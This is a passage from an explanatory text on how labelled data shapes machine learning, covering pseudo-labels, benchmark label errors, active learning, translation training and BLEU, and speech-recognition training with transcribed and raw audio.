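Banko and Brill had already found errors that do not cancel out. They trained ten classifiers on a million correctly labelled words, ran them over the rest of the collection, and added the examples on which all ten agreed to the training data. Labels that a model produces for further training are now called pseudo-labels. Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million pseudo-labelled words, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million, whereas it had kept rising with correct labels. The classifiers made the same mistakes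 and agreed most often on easy cases, so the added examples were a distorted sample.

Systematic errors are common even in the test sets researchers use to measure progress. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular test sets. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or each of a sample in the two largest sets. The estimated share of errors averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to 10% in a collection of sketches. It was about 6% for ImageNet, though a closer review by experts put it nearer 20%. Most of the additional cases were pictures showing two of the listed objects, so their labels were more often incomplete than false.

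These errors keep the measured error rate above zero, since even a perfect system would be marked wrong wherever the test label is wrong. They can also make a worse system score higher. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a different label. The network that ranked first by the original labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and a much smaller network went from last to first. The larger networks reproduced the annotators' systematic errors, but Northcutt and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had picked up these errors in training or whether researchers had selected designs that happened to match a flawed test. Over the whole test the ranking hardly changed, because such pictures were only about 3% of it. If their share rose to 9%, a network of 18 layers would overtake one of 50.

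### Choosing examples instead of adding them

Each new random example improves accuracy less, partly because it repeats more of what earlier ones contained. In the earlier example of a blood-sugar cut-off for a disease, if the cut-off separates the sick from the healthy perfectly and patients are spread evenly over the range, labels for 1,000 random patients leave the cut-off uncertain by roughly a thousandth of the range. A doctor who always tests the patient in the middle of the remaining gap needs ten labels to do as well, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. With random patients the error follows a power law with a *b* of 1, and with chosen patients it falls exponentially. The limit that Ben-David and colleagues proved for unlabelled data does not apply here, because their learner cannot choose which inputs receive labels.

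Real tasks have no single line to search along, but Sorscher and colleagues showed that error can still fall exponentially in theory. They analysed a simple classifier trained on a collection after discarding the easy examples, those far from the boundary between the two classes. Keeping a fixed fraction of the examples helped at first, but then the power law returned. Error continued to fall exponentially if they kept a smaller fraction as the collection grew. When data was scarce, it was better to keep the easy examples, because a classifier that has not learned the basic pattern gains more from them.

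The gain from keeping only hard examples depends on knowing which examples are hard. In theory, if the classifier used to rank the examples has a boundary 10 degrees off the true one, there is no further benefit in keeping less than 24% of a very large collection. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Sorscher and colleagues tried ten ways of ranking ImageNet pictures, and most did poorly. The best let them discard about 20% of the pictures with almost no loss of accuracy, which is far from an exponential gain, though ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative pictures. Most of the rankings also need labels, so they save computing but not annotation. One exception used a self-supervised network to group the pictures and treated those far from every group's centre as hard.

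*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argued that methods which score each example separately cannot beat the power law when they keep 30% of the data or less. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reported better results with generated pictures. Training a classifier on generated pictures that were hard for it to classify matched ordinary training with 7.5 times less data on 100 ImageNet categories and 20 times less on all 1,000. Generated pictures are a favourable case because a program can keep producing candidates.

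When people have to do the labelling, the usual method is active learning, in which a partly trained system selects the next examples to label. Banko and Brill used it on their confusable words. With the same number of labels, it gave higher accuracy than random selection, and the advantage was greater when the pool of examples was larger. They had to pick half of each batch at random, because a batch of only uncertain cases was too skewed towards difficult ones.

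More recent tests show smaller gains. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, ran each experiment 20 times on three image collections. Choosing what to label improved average accuracy by 1–4% over random choice. Training on altered copies of the labelled pictures, or starting from a pretrained network, improved it by up to 60%, usually with less computing. Some of that benefit came from networks pretrained on ImageNet, whose labels other people had already paid for. The best selection methods still added a little accuracy when combined with these techniques, and none was clearly better than the others.

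Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) found clear differences between selection methods on text and tables, but on images all the methods, including random selection, performed similarly. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on identifying species, cites cases in which selecting only by uncertainty or only by variety did no better than random selection, and the largest gains came from combining the two. It also reports that the published accuracy of random selection differs by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, which is more than the gain that Werner and colleagues measured. In *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of the design of car-window seals, a model trained on 15,000 chosen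 examples explained as much of the variation as one trained on 30,000 random examples. However, errors were larger on average with 76,000 chosen examples than with 60,000 random ones.

Selecting which examples to train on has attracted most attention in the fine-tuning of language models, where a label is often a worked solution. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) compared published results for one model on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model scored 53.3% after fine-tuning on 59,000 solutions and 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected from them. On the hardest questions, scores were generally higher with more examples, at 28.4% after 1,000 and 64.9% after a million, although the results came from different collections and did not rise at every step.

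Dohmatob and colleagues explain the difference with a theory much like Sorscher's, in which it is better to keep only hard examples when data is plentiful and the model that produced it is already good at the task, and to keep everything otherwise. They argue that the model was strong on the average question and weak on the hardest ones. They devised this explanation to account for existing results, and it fits poorly with the model's score of 16.5% on the whole competition before fine-tuning.

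## Translation: learning from sentence pairs

In machine translation, the label for a sentence is its translation. Engineers call texts paired with their translations parallel data. Most of these texts were translated for other purposes, as the European Union's documents were. The records of the European Parliament and the United Nations became two of the standard collections.

*Just Go Parallel* (Qorib, Li and Ng, 2025) lists the sources of a Chinese–English collection of 33.9 million sentence pairs. United Nations documents supply 15.9 million, a web crawl supplies 14.2 million, and most of the rest come from Wikipedia. Nearly half of the examples are therefore diplomatic prose, regardless of what the finished system has to translate.

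People usually translate whole documents, but a training example is usually one sentence, so software has to match each sentence with its translation. One method uses a network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning in different languages get similar numbers. The software pairs each sentence with the closest one in the other language and discards pairs that are too far apart.

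### Training on pairs

A typical neural translation system has two parts. An encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into rows of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to write the translation one token at a time. At each step the decoder gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The label is the token that the human translator used at that point, and the loss for the sentence is the sum of the cross-entropies:

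*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*(t) | *x*, *y*(1), …, *y*(t−1))

Here *x* is the source sentence and *y*(t) is the token at position *t* in the human translation. Suppose a system learning to translate "the flat is large" into German as "die Wohnung ist groß" gives the four correct words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.51 = 1.53.

During training, the decoder predicts each word from the human translator's earlier words, even where it would have chosen others, so it gets a full correction at every position in the sentence. The Chinese–English collection contains about a billion English tokens, each of which is a label when the system translates into English.

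Statistical systems, which came before neural ones, learned from the same kind of pairs. They counted how often a short phrase in one language appeared opposite a phrase in the other and stored the results in a table. To translate, they looked for a combination of phrases that was probable according to the table and also read like ordinary text in the target language. From about 2014 researchers replaced the tables with a single network, which could use much more of the sentence as context. By 2016 neural systems were ahead in both automatic scores and human judgements, as Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017) recount in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. They add that neural systems fail without a large collection of sentence pairs. The move to neural systems therefore made parallel data more valuable.

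### What BLEU measures

Researchers have compared most of these systems by BLEU, a score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation of the same text. BLEU takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

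BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The factor *B* penalises short output, since a system could otherwise score well by writing only the words it was most likely to get right. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the human translation and less than 1 if the output is shorter. Researchers usually multiply the final score by 100.

If the human translation is "the committee approved the budget on Monday" and the system writes "the committee rejected the budget on Monday", six of the system's seven words match, as do four of its six two-word sequences, two of its five three-word sequences and one of its four four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these fractions is about 0.49, a BLEU score of 49, although the system's translation reverses the meaning. A paraphrase such as "on Monday members passed the spending plan" would score 0, because it shares no three-word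 sequence with the human translation.

Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, which evens out much of this unfairness. BLEU can separate a system that works from one that doesn't, but it is much less reliable for ranking two good systems. Scores for different target languages are not comparable.

### Learning to translate without pairs

Many languages have little parallel data, and so do many combinations of major languages, such as German and Russian. A system can translate from German to English and then to Russian, but it still needs sentence pairs for both steps. Artetxe and colleagues tried to remove the need for pairs by training on separate collections of text in each language.

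Their method needs a shared starting point for the two languages. Software first gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear around it, so that "dog" ends up near "cat" in English and "Hund" near "Katze" in German. Because people write about similar things in both languages, the two sets of embeddings have roughly similar shapes, and software can rotate one to line up with the other. This resembles the codebreaker's reasoning in the shifted-alphabet example. Artetxe and colleagues began the matching with numerals, which look the same in both languages. Later systems instead pretrained one large network on text in both languages.

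The matched words give at best a word-by-word translation in the wrong order. Denoising teaches the system to write proper sentences. The software swaps neighbouring words at random, four times in an eight-word sentence, and trains the system to restore the original. Without the swaps, the system could copy its input. One encoder handles both languages, so after this training engineers can encode a German sentence and pass the result to the English decoder.

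Back-translation then trains the system on translation itself. The system translates a real German sentence into English, probably badly, and the software pairs that English, as the input, with the original German, as the label. The next step does the same starting with a real English sentence. The cycle repeats throughout training, and the inputs improve as the system does. Unlike in Banko and Brill's pseudo-labelled examples, the errors are in the input, and the label is always a sentence that a person wrote.

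Artetxe and colleagues' system scored 15.1 BLEU from English to French, while replacing each word with its nearest match scored 6.3. From French to English, the system scored 15.6, which rose to 21.8 when they added 100,000 sentence pairs.

### Why a poor start never recovers

The weakness of back-translation is that training checks only whether the system recovers the original sentence, not whether the sentence in the middle is a correct translation. The system could pass this check with zero loss by copying every German sentence unchanged, or by using any other consistent code.

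Kim, Graça and Ney (2020), in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, tested unsupervised translation on two toy languages, one of lower-case letters and the other of capitals. The system had to learn to change the case. When each letter and its capital started with the same embedding, it succeeded in all ten runs. When they started with separate embeddings, it succeeded in only two and copied its input in the others. The loss reached zero every time, so it could not be used to tell which runs had failed.

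Translation between real languages depended on the starting point in the same way. Kim and colleagues pretrained one network on 10,000 sentences, and no amount of later training made it a reasonable translator. Another network, pretrained on 20 million sentences, needed only 100,000 more to reach 20 BLEU.

Their weaker systems often copied whole phrases of Russian or Chinese into the English output. Kim and colleagues reduced this copying by no longer indicating the input language to the encoder, which raised the Russian-to-English score from 4.3 to 11.9. They could not fix confusions between words that appear in similar contexts. One system translated a German headline about four maps of Munich in 1856 as "Austrailia 1856: Eight things that can keep your way to the UK". Four and eight appear in similar contexts, so text in the two languages gives little indication that "Vier" means four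 rather than eight. Classifiers trained without labels can fail in the same way.

### Ten tasks with and without pairs

Kim and colleagues then compared three kinds of training on ten translation tasks. The supervised systems learned from all the available pairs. The semi-supervised ones also learned from 4 or 10 million back-translated sentences. The unsupervised ones learned only from unpaired text, up to 100 million sentences in each language.

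| Task | Supervised | Semi-supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 39.5 | 43.6 | 23.8 |
| English to German | 39.1 | 41.0 | 20.2 |
| Russian to English | 29.1 | 30.8 | 12.0 |
| English to Russian | 24.7 | 28.8 | 9.4 |
| Chinese to English | 26.2 | 25.9 | 1.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.6 | 42.7 | 2.5 |
| Kazakh to English | 10.3 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| English to Kazakh | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
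| Gujarati to English | 9.9 | 14.2 | 0.6 |
| English to Gujarati | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Unsupervised training came last on every task. Where it scored below 3 BLEU, it was hardly translating at all. It worked best for German and English, which are closely related and already have millions of sentence pairs. It failed for Kazakh and Gujarati, which most needed a method that works without pairs because they had so few. The supervised systems also did badly on these two languages, because each had less than 2 million words of paired English text, against 145 million for German.

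Supervised systems needed very few sentence pairs to match or beat the unsupervised ones. For German and English, a system trained on 50,000 pairs plus back-translation did better than one trained on 100 million unpaired sentences in each language. Without back-translation, 100,000 pairs were enough. For Russian, 20,000 pairs plus back-translation matched the unsupervised system. The comparison favoured the unsupervised systems, because they trained on news text, like the test, while the pairs covered many other subjects.

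Adding more unpaired text helped little. For German and English, training on a million sentences in each language scored within about 2 BLEU of training on 100 million. The kind of text mattered much more. The score from German to English fell from 23.3 to 11.5 when political documents replaced the news text in one language. From English to Chinese, 28.6 million Chinese sentences of newspaper text from 1995 to 2008 gave 1.9 BLEU, while 1.7 million sentences of web news from roughly the same years as the English text gave 15.1. The low Chinese score in the table was therefore partly due to mismatched text. Even with matched text, the system scored far below the supervised system's 39.6.

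Kim and colleagues tested one unsupervised method, on networks small enough to fit on a single graphics processor with 12 gigabytes of memory. Larger networks might have narrowed the gap, especially for German. But the starting point determined the result in their experiments, and a good starting point is hardest to get for distant languages with little text.

### Language models that nobody trained to translate

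Around the same time, large language models began to translate well, although nobody had deliberately given them translation examples. If they had learned this from next-word prediction without any sentence pairs, they would have succeeded where unsupervised translation failed.

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for another explanation in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. They searched its 780 billion tokens for passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, then searched those for sentences that were translations of each other. Only 0.34% of passages contained such a pair, but the engineers had unintentionally collected more than 30 million pairs, with at least thousands for every language.

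The pairs were of good quality. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary French-to-English system on 3.3 million of them, and it scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection. Some of the hidden pairs had each sentence labelled with the name of its language, written in that language, as in "Français:". When the researchers used this layout to ask PaLM for translations out of English, the share of answers in the right language rose from 69% to 97%. PaLM could already translate better than earlier tests suggested, and it did so when the request looked like the examples in its data.

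Finding sentence pairs in a model's training data doesn't prove that the model needed them to learn to translate. Three groups of researchers tested whether such pairs are necessary by training small models from scratch and controlling the training data.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English together with French, German or Spanish. Some models learned from ordinary web text and others from the same text without the documents that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total. Removing those documents lowered the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8.

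They then put back one type of document at a time. Documents containing real translations, such as thesis abstracts in two languages, dictionaries and Airbnb listings, made up only 14% of what they had removed, or about 0.3% of all the training text. Restoring these alone brought the score back to 20.2. Another 72% were documents that switched between languages without translating, such as forum discussions, and restoring those brought it only to 12.4.

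The model trained without the mixed documents often failed to change language. When asked for German, it answered in German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything, and most of its other answers were in English. Its German answers were also vaguer. One left out "immediately", and another changed a man's "kids" to his "family".

Other skills barely changed. On a German test of common-sense reasoning, the model scored 34.8 with the mixed documents and 35.0 without them. It got slightly worse at answering questions about a passage in another language on one test and slightly better on another. To find out why, Shao and colleagues examined the models' middle layers. Without the mixed documents, sentences with the same meaning still had similar representations in the two languages, but matching words were much less likely to. A model can apparently learn roughly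 what a foreign sentence is about from separate texts, but it needs translations to learn which word to write.

Qorib and colleagues separated the effect of pairing from the effect of the sentences themselves. They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights, mostly on English, and added the same Chinese and Indonesian sentences and their English translations in different arrangements. The table gives BLEU scores when the request contained no examples.

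| Arrangement of the added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Translations present but not next to each other | 2.0 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Translations next to each other, throughout training | 22.0 | 27.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Translations next to each other, at the end of training | 35.9 | 35.4 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
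| A separate model for each direction, pairs at the end | 44.2 | 41.9 | 28.5 | 16.1 |

The second and third rows come from the same sentences and the same amount of training, but only the model trained with each sentence beside its translation could write Indonesian translations. When a translation follows its source, the label at each position in the translation is the translator's next word, as in supervised training. Next-word training therefore includes supervised translation wherever the text contains a translation.

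A model trained only on English-to-Indonesian pairs learned to produce the label from the input but not the reverse, and it scored 0.07 when translating Indonesian to English. Timing also mattered, since a model that read all its pairs at the start of training could no longer translate by the end. The quality of the pairs mattered less. Qorib and colleagues discarded the 71% of Indonesian pairs and 26% of Chinese pairs that an automatic checker rated worst. Without examples in the request, English to Chinese improved sharply, but the other directions hardly changed. With five examples, the filtered model was slightly worse. They ran each experiment once, so small differences in the scores may be chance.

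### Whether larger models need the pairs

Models with about a billion weights are tiny by 2026 standards. Briakou and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether size changes the result, because they tested models of two sizes. In the training data, they replaced text containing translations, about 0.5% of the total, with other mixed-language text. The table shows average BLEU for translation into English, with five examples in the request.

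| Weights | Languages | With pairs | Without pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | French, German, Spanish, Italian | 14.8 | 8.9 | 40% |
| 1 billion | 11 with less text, such as Arabic | 5.7 | 2.1 | 63% |
| 8 billion | French, German, Spanish, Italian | 30.4 | 27.4 | 10% |
| 8 billion | 11 with less text, such as Arabic | 21.4 | 18.7 | 13% |
| 8 billion | 29 with the least text, such as Nepali | 6.6 | 5.0 | 24% |

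The effect clearly shrinks as models grow. The larger model could make better use of weak clues, and even when the researchers removed almost all non-English text, it could still translate somewhat from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Some of this ability may come from text that the filters missed. The larger model was also trained on no more text than the smaller one, so it was probably undertrained.

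If the trend continues, a model with hundreds of billions of weights trained without any pairs might translate French or German almost as well. This extrapolates from two points, since none of the three studies removed the pairs from a model larger than 8 billion weights. The loss was greatest for the languages with the least text, and greater model size may not help those languages as much. Briakou and colleagues found that the number of hidden pairs closely follows the amount of ordinary text in a language (a correlation of 0.94), so a language with little text also has few translations on the web.

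Developers have no reason to remove the pairs, and large models are trained on many more of them than Kim and colleagues' systems needed. Language models are trained most like the semi-supervised systems in their table, which combined a lot of ordinary text with some translations and did best on nine of the ten tasks. The model learns to write each language well from the ordinary text, and learns how the languages correspond from a small share of translations. Language models have therefore reduced the need for deliberately collected parallel data in major languages, but this doesn't show that a system can learn to translate well without any pairs.

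### Translation in 2026

General language models now lead machine translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual comparison in which people judge the output. In 2025, Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top performer in 14 language pairs, according to Localazy's *The great LLM translation war pt 2 2026* (2026), and its translations were at least as good as the human ones in 10 of them. Professional human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 pairs that people judged. Localazy sells a translation product, but it sensibly cautions that the judges may have been responding to style or word choice. Most teams that entered had adapted a language model.

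At this level the automatic scores stop being useful. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialised neural metrics, which judge meaning better than BLEU does, would rank translations from the 2025 round as people had. On a scale where 0 is no agreement and 100 is the same order, the best of these metrics reached 5 for English to Chinese and 9 for English to Russian. General language models comparing two translations at a time reached 23 and 31, still far from good enough to replace human judges.

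Wu and colleagues did not train on sentence pairs for their own 2026 entry. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 translate each text eight times, each time trying to improve on the last attempt, and then used Gemini to pick the best translation. Other entries in the programme, which appears in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, still involve training. Yandex, for example, adapted a model with 235 billion weights and then trained an 8-billion-weight model on its translations. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it lets a model produce the labels that translators once supplied.

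The organisers presented their findings on the 2026 round in October. The title refers to "contrastive" human evaluation, in which judges compare competing translations of the same text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the entries automatically across 21 language pairs. GPT 5.5 and the entries Wayfinder and Lumen came near the top, and small open models near the bottom. People correcting a draft translation had the best average rank, 1.3, while people translating from scratch averaged 13.3. This ranking fits the 2025 human judgements, but it cannot establish that unaided translators are now worse than the leading models, because the metrics that Wu and colleagues tested agreed poorly with people.

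These results mostly concern languages with plenty of text. For 2026 the organisers added several languages with much less text, including Ladin and Ligurian, spoken in Italy, and Northern Sámi (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). One team built its Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and translation rules. This approach is older than statistical translation and needs no sentence pairs.

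Meta went back to collecting paired data for Omnilingual MT, released in March 2026, to reach 1,600 languages, but the system still writes many of them poorly. Kim and colleagues' systems had already done worse when translating into a rare language, with BLEU scores of 10.3 from Kazakh to English and 2.4 from English to Kazakh. BLEU scores in two languages are not strictly comparable, but a system translating into English can draw on a vast supply of English text to write fluently, and most of the 1,600 languages have no such supply.

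## Speech recognition: learning from transcribed audio

A speech recogniser's word error rate is based on the smallest number of changes that would turn its text into the correct transcript:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the transcript

If a speaker says "a man said to the universe sir I exist" and the system writes "a man set to the universe sir exist", one of the nine words is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 22%. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. Researchers who work across many languages often count characters instead, partly because some languages put no spaces between words. One wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so a 5% character error rate is much worse than a 5% word error rate.

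Spelling and punctuation conventions also affect the score. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that standardising the text before scoring cut the word error rate by up to half on several test sets, usually because of a quirk such as contractions being split in two in the reference transcripts. Small differences between scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence that one system is more accurate than another.

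### Matching sounds to text

A recogniser typically cuts a recording into short overlapping windows called frames, one every 10 milliseconds. Ten seconds of speech gives 1,000 frames but perhaps 25 words. The transcript doesn't show where in the recording each word begins, and people speed up, slow down and pause, so software cannot divide the frames evenly among the words.

A classifier that names the sound in each frame needs a label for each frame. These labels can come from hand-marking, as in TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 short English recordings in which people marked the start and end of every phoneme (a distinct sound of a language, such as the first sound in "ship"). Marking thousands of hours this way was impractical, so engineers used forced alignment, in which an existing recogniser estimates where each sound in the transcript falls in the recording. They used those estimates as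 frame labels.

By 2012 several groups were training deep networks on such labels. The standard test was Switchboard, which consists of recorded telephone conversations. After training on the same 309 hours of calls, the older kind of system had a word error rate of 27.4% and the deep network 18.5%. The older kind needed 2,000 hours of calls, about six and a half times as much, and several extra processing steps to reach 18.6%. The quality of the frame labels still limited the network's accuracy, and improving the alignment alone had lowered its error rate from 19.6% to 18.6%. In 2016 Microsoft measured people's error rate on Switchboard at about 5.9% and reported that its own system did slightly better.

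Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss function that makes frame labels unnecessary. For each frame, the network gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank", which means that no new letter starts there. To read out the text, software merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. A blank between two letters keeps them separate, as in the double "l" of "hello". Over three frames, five sequences turn into "hi": h-h-i, h-i-i, h-i-blank, h-blank-i and blank-h-i. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that give the correct transcript and takes the negative logarithm:

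*L* = −log Σ *p*(sequence)

Suppose the only symbols are h, i and blank, and an untrained network gives each a probability of 1/3 in every frame. Each three-frame sequence has a probability of 1/27, so the five that spell "hi" have a total probability of 5/27, and the loss is 1.69. Training raises the probability of each of the five in proportion to its share of that total. Sequences that already fit the audio a little better therefore get more of the correction, and over many recordings the network learns roughly where the letters belong without being given their positions.

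CTC chooses the symbol for each frame without regard to the symbols it chooses for other frames, so it is poor at telling "their" from "there". Developers often correct this with a separate language model trained on ordinary text. Sequence-to-sequence models use context to choose between such words within one network. They work like the translation systems described earlier, except that the encoder reads audio. The decoder takes account of the words it has already written and learns which part of the audio to use for each new token.

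### From 12,000 hours to 680,000

Once training needed only a transcript for each recording, the amount of transcribed audio became the main limit. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a recogniser that Baidu trained with CTC on 11,940 hours of English speech, 8,600 of which belonged to the company.

Some of Baidu's recordings were long clips with unreliable transcripts. The team used an earlier recogniser to align the transcripts with the audio, cut the clips at silences into pieces of about seven seconds, and trained a filter to discard bad pieces. The filter lowered the error rate in the transcripts from 17% to 5% and kept more than half the pieces. Transcribing everything from scratch would have been expensive. Paid workers took about 27 seconds to transcribe a five-second clip from the test sets. At that rate, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need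 about 32 years to transcribe the training set once.

The error rate fell from 29.2% with 120 hours of training audio to 13.8% with 1,200 hours and 8.5% with 12,000, close to the power law described earlier. On clean recordings from LibriSpeech, the system had an error rate of 5.33%, compared with 5.83% for the paid workers. People still did much better on recordings made in noisy places, with an error rate of 11.8% compared with the system's 21.8%. Amodei and colleagues suspected that adding new speakers, rooms and microphones would help more than adding hours, but they didn't have the labels to test this.

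In 2022, Radford and colleagues introduced OpenAI's Whisper, which they trained on 680,000 hours of audio that already had matching text on the web. Training on labels that come with the data and contain errors is called weak supervision. About 117,000 of the hours were in languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English text, so the model also learned to translate.

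The labels used to train Whisper needed a lot of cleaning. The team wrote rules to remove transcripts produced by other recognisers, which could often be identified by their lack of commas or capital letters. They trained a first model, looked at the sources on which it made the most errors, and removed those with misaligned or partial text. Some systematic errors remained. Many captions named the speaker, so early versions of Whisper guessed names that the audio didn't contain, until the team trained them further on captions without names. Most of the 9,000 hours labelled as Welsh-to-English translation was actually English speech with English captions.

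Whisper averaged a 12.8% word error rate on 13 English test sets that it had not trained on. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers beat it by only a fraction of a percentage point. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, takes these results as a sign that scale and diversity can replace carefully curated data. "Replace" is too strong, because Whisper's training data needed cleaning, but its labels certainly cost much less than Baidu's.

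Radford and colleagues also trained a medium-sized Whisper on portions of the collection. The table gives word error rates.

| Hours of audio with text | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

In English, the last twelvefold increase in training audio removed only one percentage point from the error rate. The other languages were still improving, because most of them had far less audio. Across languages, the error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's training audio. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether English had levelled off because the model was near human accuracy or because it was too small for so much data.

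### Learning from raw audio

The main alternative to training on transcripts is self-supervised training on recordings alone. The best-known method is wav2vec 2.0, which researchers at Facebook, now Meta, published in 2020. One part of the network turns each 20 milliseconds of audio into a list of numbers. The software then hides some stretches, and for each hidden moment the rest of the network has to pick the right item out of 101 candidates, 100 of which come from other hidden moments in the same recording. The loss is cross-entropy over the candidates. Guessing at random gives a loss of log 101, about 4.6, and the network can do better only by learning which sounds tend to occur together.

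This pretraining gives the network useful representations of speech but does not link them to letters. Engineers add a layer that outputs letters and fine-tune the whole network on transcribed audio, usually with CTC. For clean English read aloud, minutes of transcribed audio can be enough if a language model trained on ordinary text helps choose the words. The method still needs labels, though far fewer, and often needs text as well.

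Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings, but the gap was wide on the other test sets. Whisper's error rate was 9.0% against 29.9% for wav2vec 2.0 on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, and 17.6% against 34.8% on telephone calls between friends and family. The average was 12.8% against 29.3%. Some of this gap may come from the text standardisation, which the team developed by studying Whisper's mistakes. Whisper also learned from varied labels and the wav2vec 2.0 model from audiobook labels, so the comparison is better evidence about the transcripts used for fine-tuning than about raw audio.

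Whisper did worse than a rival pretrained on raw audio when transcribing recordings of the European Parliament, with an error rate of 13.6% against the rival's 10.6%. Radford and colleagues suggest that such rivals did better because they had pretrained on recordings from the same source and then had more transcripts from it. In other words, raw audio is more useful when it resembles the speech the system will transcribe.

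### Recognition without paired transcripts

Some researchers have tried to train speech recognizers without paired transcripts, as others have tried to train translation systems without sentence pairs. As in the codebreaking example, a program that can divide speech into groups of similar sounds can look for the assignment of groups to phonemes that makes the output read like real language.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Completely Unsupervised Phoneme Recognition by Adversarially Learning Mapping Relationships from Audio Embeddings*, sorted the sounds in TIMIT into 300 groups and used a pronouncing dictionary to turn 30,000 news sentences into phonemes. They then trained two networks against each other, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network. The first assigned a phoneme to each group, and the second learned to distinguish the resulting sequences from the news sequences.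 Six such models combined gave the right phoneme 36% of the time, compared with 5% for always guessing the most common one.

A supervised network trained on 0.1% of the labelled training sounds, roughly 160, did about as well as the unsupervised system. The unsupervised system also relied on TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries between sounds, so it still used some human annotation.

*Completely Unsupervised Speech Recognition By A Generative Adversarial Network* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for those boundaries. A program made a first guess at where each sound began, and the adversarial networks assigned phonemes. A conventional recogniser trained on that output then produced better boundaries for the next round. Over three rounds the phoneme error fell from 39.5% to 33.1%. At 33.1%, if errors were independent, only about a fifth of four-phoneme words would be entirely correct.

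The system is best known for matching a conventional supervised recogniser trained on about 30% of the transcripts. It did so with an error of 26.1%, when its text was the recordings' own transcripts with the pairing removed, which meant every recording had already been transcribed. The 33.1% error came from a fairer test that used the sound of 3,000 recordings and the transcripts of 1,000 others. Even there, the text closely matched the speech because it consisted of phoneme transcripts from the same collection. The same type of supervised recogniser had an error of 21.5% when trained on all the transcripts.

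### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Most languages have too few transcripts for Whisper's approach, so Meta's *Omnilingual ASR*, the speech counterpart of Omnilingual MT, combines raw audio with transcribed speech. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025) used the wav2vec 2.0 method to pretrain networks of up to 7 billion weights on 4.3 million hours of raw audio. They then fine-tuned the networks on transcribed speech in more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had never had a recogniser. They report about 120,000 hours of transcribed speech, although the sources they list add up to about 178,000.

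Even with so much raw audio, results depended heavily on the amount of transcribed speech. The best model got 3.1% of characters wrong on average in languages with more than 50 hours of it, and 18.0% in languages with under 10 hours. Its error rate was below 10% in 236 of the 249 languages in the first group, but in only 195 of the 546 in the second. Part of the difference comes from the tests, because the recordings that Meta commissioned for new languages contain spontaneous speech and background noise, while many older collections contain clean readings.

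In a further experiment, Keren and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring two models on the same recordings, one trained with the new transcripts and one without. In languages that had no other transcripts, the new ones reduced the character error from 47.0% to 22.6%. In 13 languages that already had some, the error fell from 39.5% to 11.5%, probably because the older transcripts came mostly from people reading aloud in quiet rooms.

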